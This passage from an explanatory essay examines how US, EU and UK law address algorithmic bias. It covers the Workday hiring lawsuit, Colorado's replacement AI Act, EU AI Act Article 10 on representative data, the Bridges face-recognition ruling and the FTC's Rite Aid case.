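The order could not repeal a statute, so workers can still bring their own claims. The most closely watched case is against Workday, whose software many large employers use to screen applicants. Derek Mobley sued in 2023, claiming that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled, according to WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026). He said that more than 100 employers had rejected him, one of them less than an hour after he applied in the middle of the night. In 2024, the judge dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination but let the disparate-impact claims proceed. She accepted that a software supplier could be liable as an employer's agent if the employer had delegated part of the hiring decision to it.

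*Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) reported that the judge again refused to dismiss claims against Workday in June 2026. In November, Workday asked her to split the age-discrimination part of the case, which covers about 15,000 people, into individual suits. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) gives the hearing date as 9 March 2027. Many applicants could not afford to prove a statistical disparity alone, so her ruling on the request may decide whether most of the claims survive. None of these procedural rulings establishes that the software discriminated. Federal law gives employers an easier defence in age cases, since they need only show that they relied on a reasonable factor other than age.

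Some states have moved in the opposite direction from the federal government. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect on workers. Under California regulations from October 2025, an employer's bias testing, or lack of it, is relevant evidence in a discrimination case. Mills reports that a Connecticut law in force since October 2026 bars employers from defending themselves by blaming the AI.

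New York City requires annual bias audits of automated hiring tools and can fine employers up to $1,500 a day for a violation, but in December 2025 the state comptroller judged the city's enforcement ineffective. The audits compare selection or scoring rates, so even a careful audit could miss a tool that makes more mistakes about one group.

### Colorado's AI Act

Colorado went further in 2024 with a law requiring developers and users of high-risk AI to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. It also required risk-management programmes and annual impact assessments, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). Businesses objected to the cost, and legislators delayed its start to June 2026. In April 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law, and the state's attorney general agreed not to enforce it while the court considered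 the request.

Colorado's governor signed a replacement for the state's AI Act on 14 May 2026, before the original had taken effect. Law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains that the new law drops the duty of care and the impact assessments. From 1 January 2027, unless the xAI case delays it, organisations must tell people when software materially influences an important decision about them, such as one on a job, loan or university place. If the decision goes against someone, the organisation must explain the software's role within 30 days. The person can correct inaccurate data and, where commercially reasonable, have a human reconsider the decision.

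The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* also requires developers to describe to their customers the categories of training data and the system's "known limitations". A developer would have to disclose a gap it found through testing but would have no known gap to report if it never tested, so this clause does little to encourage testing. The old duty of reasonable care would have made it harder to defend not knowing about a gap.

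Only the attorney general can enforce the new requirements, and must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation first. People can still sue under the state's existing discrimination laws, and the new Act requires courts to divide liability between developer and user according to fault. It also voids contract terms that would shift one company's liability for discrimination onto the other. The Act largely exempts medical devices regulated by the Food and Drug Administration, so most of it would not apply to the skin classifier.

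The attorney general's office has said it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while organisations adapt. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that this promise isn't binding, and asks for at least twelve months after the final rules. For people subject to automated decisions, the drawback is that careless violations may go unpunished.

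California's rules on automated decisions also start on 1 January 2027. They cover only systems that substantially replace human decision-making (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). Colorado's law can apply even when a person makes the final decision.

### Europe's requirement for representative data

The European Union's AI Act regulates training data directly. The current text of *Article 10*, published by the European Commission, requires the training, validation and testing data for high-risk systems to be "relevant, sufficiently representative", and as complete and error-free as possible for the system's purpose. The data must also have suitable statistical properties for the people or groups on whom the system will be used, and reflect the place and setting where it will operate. Lesion images from Finland might therefore be adequate for a Finnish clinic but not for one in Brazil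 or Portugal.

Developers must also look for gaps in the data and for biases that could endanger health, infringe fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. They must take appropriate measures against the biases they find. Another clause covers their assumptions about what the data measure, which matters because Ceccon and colleagues' experiments suggest that false labels can do more damage than leaving people out of the data. The American health-care program that treated cost as a measure of illness might have passed a count of Black and white patients, but its developers would have had trouble justifying that assumption.

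Testing for bias often requires sensitive information. A record of skin tone, for example, may reveal ethnic origin, and European data protection law restricts the use of such data. From August 2026, Article 10(5) of the original AI Act would have let developers of high-risk systems use it to detect and correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* deleted that paragraph before it applied and moved the permission to a new Article 4a, which took effect on 27 July 2026.

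Under Article 4a, developers may use sensitive data only where strictly necessary. According to the law firm Cooley, the Commission had proposed a looser standard, but legislators rejected it. Developers must show that artificial or anonymised data wouldn't work, restrict access, keep the data from other parties, record their reasons and delete the data once they have corrected the bias. The ban on sharing protects patients but may make independent audits harder. The new article also extends the permission to organisations that use high-risk systems and to makers of other AI systems, without obliging them to look for bias.

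Article 10 itself does not apply yet. The amending regulation postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late.

| System | Original date | Present date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, including those for hiring, education and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems in regulated products, including medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

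The exam reader falls in the first row and the skin classifier in the second, assuming it needs outside certification as a medical device. The bird app isn't high-risk, so Article 10 will never apply to it. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The Commission can also limit the requirements for medical devices where existing product law gives equal protection. A skin classifier launched in 2027 could therefore stay on sale for years without meeting Article 10, though it would still have to meet medical-device law.

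### Bridges and the duty to check

The Equality Act already requires British public bodies to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination. In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal applied this duty to live face recognition. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, had challenged the force after its cameras scanned crowds on a Cardiff shopping street in December 2017 and at a protest he attended in March 2018.

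Nobody proved that the software was biased. The manufacturer said it had trained the software on roughly equal numbers of men and women and a wide range of ethnic groups, but kept the details secret for commercial reasons. The police force could not work out the error rates itself, because the system deleted the images of everyone who didn't produce a match. The force argued that an officer checked each match before acting on it.

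The court held that the force had breached its duty by never taking reasonable steps to find out whether the software had an unacceptable bias by race or sex. It understood the manufacturer's wish for secrecy but ruled that the force still had to meet its duty. It also held that the human check was not enough, since people also make mistakes when identifying faces. The court separately found that officers had too much discretion over whom to put on the watch list and where to use the cameras, and that the force's data protection assessment was inadequate.

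An NHS hospital that bought the skin classifier would be in a similar position. If the seller said the program's performance on dark skin was confidential, the hospital would need to run its own test or find another product. The judgment came a year before police upgraded the face search of the Police National Database, so they already had a legal reason to test new software before using it.

The duty concerns how a public body makes a decision, not what it decides, so a police force that measured an error gap and considered it seriously might lawfully continue using the classifier. The duty also applies only to public bodies and others carrying out public functions, so the classifier's manufacturer would normally fall outside it.

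### Rite Aid

In December 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) used consumer protection law against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that had run face recognition in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020 to spot people it suspected of earlier shoplifting or other trouble. The FTC alleged that the system produced thousands of false matches, and that employees followed customers, searched them or ordered them to leave. One of the people they searched was an 11-year-old girl. According to the complaint, false matches were more likely in stores in mostly Black and Asian areas.

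The FTC can act against a practice as unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. Its case against Rite Aid was mainly about carelessness. The FTC alleged that the company had not tested the system's accuracy before using it, had stored poor-quality photographs, had barely trained its staff and had not tracked false matches. In one five-day period, a single stored photograph produced more than 900 alerts in over 130 stores across the country. Monitoring would have caught the error, since one person could not have visited all those stores in that time.

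Rite Aid denied the allegations but agreed to a settlement that banned it from using face recognition for surveillance for five years and required it to delete the photographs and any algorithms built from them. Because the case settled, no court decided whether the FTC's theory was correct.

The same reasoning could apply to a skin classifier sold to the public. A missed melanoma is a serious injury, and a user can't avoid it because a false "benign" result looks like a true one. The benefit of catching other cancers doesn't justify the company's failure to test the product on dark skin, because the company could have done that testing and kept the benefit.

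### The planned British framework

In November 2026, the British government announced that it would legally require rigorous, independent testing of police technologies for bias by age, gender and race. The *Bridges* ruling had left each force to decide how to check its software. A new watchdog would advise on standards and could, in extreme cases, seek a court injunction to stop a force from using a technology. A legal code of practice would bind the police, and a separate code would cover shops and other businesses.

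These plans are not yet law. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) describes them as high-level proposals, and the government still has to put its Police Reform Bill before Parliament. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, supports the plan, but his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) lists several questions the government has not settled: who will judge whether a technology is acceptable, how national standards will emerge, how the government will enforce the rules on businesses, and whether the watchdog will have enough money.

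A test for bias also needs a pass mark. The Police National Database search had almost no false positives at one threshold but a large gap between demographic groups at another. A rule that requires testing but lets forces choose any threshold afterwards would therefore give little protection. The announcement does not address this.

### Is "sufficiently representative" too vague?

Critics of Article 10 argue that developers can't comply with a standard nobody has defined. Suppose 5% of a clinic's patients have dark skin. A developer could match that share, raise it to the 12% that minimised overall error in the earlier example based on Rolf and colleagues' formula, or collect equal numbers from each group. Each choice is representative in some sense. Alloula and colleagues' experiments imply that even a perfectly balanced collection may leave an error gap, so a company could satisfy a rule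 about data and still sell a classifier that fails one group.

The usual reply is that law often relies on open standards such as "reasonable care", which courts, regulators and technical standards make more precise over time. The wording also leaves little doubt in some cases, such as a test set with five cancers on dark skin, which is too small to show whether a product is safe for dark-skinned patients. Legislators had already softened the Commission's first draft from 2021, which would have required data to be "free of errors and complete", a standard that most large collections cannot meet.

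Regulators can calculate how many test cases a developer needs to estimate a miss rate within a given margin of error, but no formula reliably predicts how many training images will close a gap. The most enforceable reading of Article 10 of the EU AI Act would therefore focus on whether the developer tested on representative data and what it did about the results. Until the Act's technical standards are ready, a small company can't be sure how much data is enough.

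### Does effect-based liability punish blameless error?

The objection to disparate impact is that an employer can break the law without meaning to discriminate or knowing that its software does. This seems unfair if the employer bought a respected product and had no reason to expect a problem. The executive order adds that fear of liability may lead employers to adjust their decisions by race, which is itself discrimination.

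Defenders can answer that an unequal effect is only the first step of the claim. The employer can still justify the practice, and loses at the third step only if it refuses a workable alternative. Title VII allows compensatory and punitive damages only for intentional discrimination. An employer that loses a disparate impact case may have to change its practice and pay lost wages, which is closer to correcting a mistake than to punishment. Without the doctrine, the rejected applicants would bear all the harm from a mistake they could not see or prevent.

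This answer is strong for employers that could have tested their software, but weaker for a small business that can't afford a validation study and may settle a claim it would have won. Making suppliers share the liability, which Mobley seeks in his case and Colorado's Act allows, would put more of the cost on the companies best able to find the error. The concern about race-based adjustments has some merit, but better data and a better choice of model can reduce a disparity without treating any applicant differently because of race.

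### Where the law and the moral accounts part

In *Bridges*, the court found a breach without finding that the software was biased or had wrongly matched anyone. That is difficult to explain if an unequal error is wrong only when it causes harm. The ruling fits Douglas's idea of negligence much better, since the force took a risk with other people's interests without trying to learn how large the risk was.

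Discrimination law is also narrower than Thomsen's account because it protects only listed characteristics, such as race, sex and age. A left-handed pupil whose answers the exam reader misread would normally have no disparate impact claim, even if the error was easily avoidable. Article 10 could help her more, because it requires representative data for any group on whom a system will be used.

Kassam and Marino's view differs from the law on accurate predictions. They would object to a hiring program that perfectly predicts which employees prejudiced managers will promote. A court might accept those promotions as evidence of good work, and the employer could then defend the program as job-related. To win at that point, rejected applicants would have to show that the promotion records were unfair or offer an alternative that served the employer equally well.

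The law also depends on dates and places in ways that morality doesn't. Article 10 won't apply to a company that launches the skin classifier in Europe in July 2028 with no images of dark skin in its data, but it will apply if the company launches a month later. The risk to patients and the company's reasons for testing are the same in both months.
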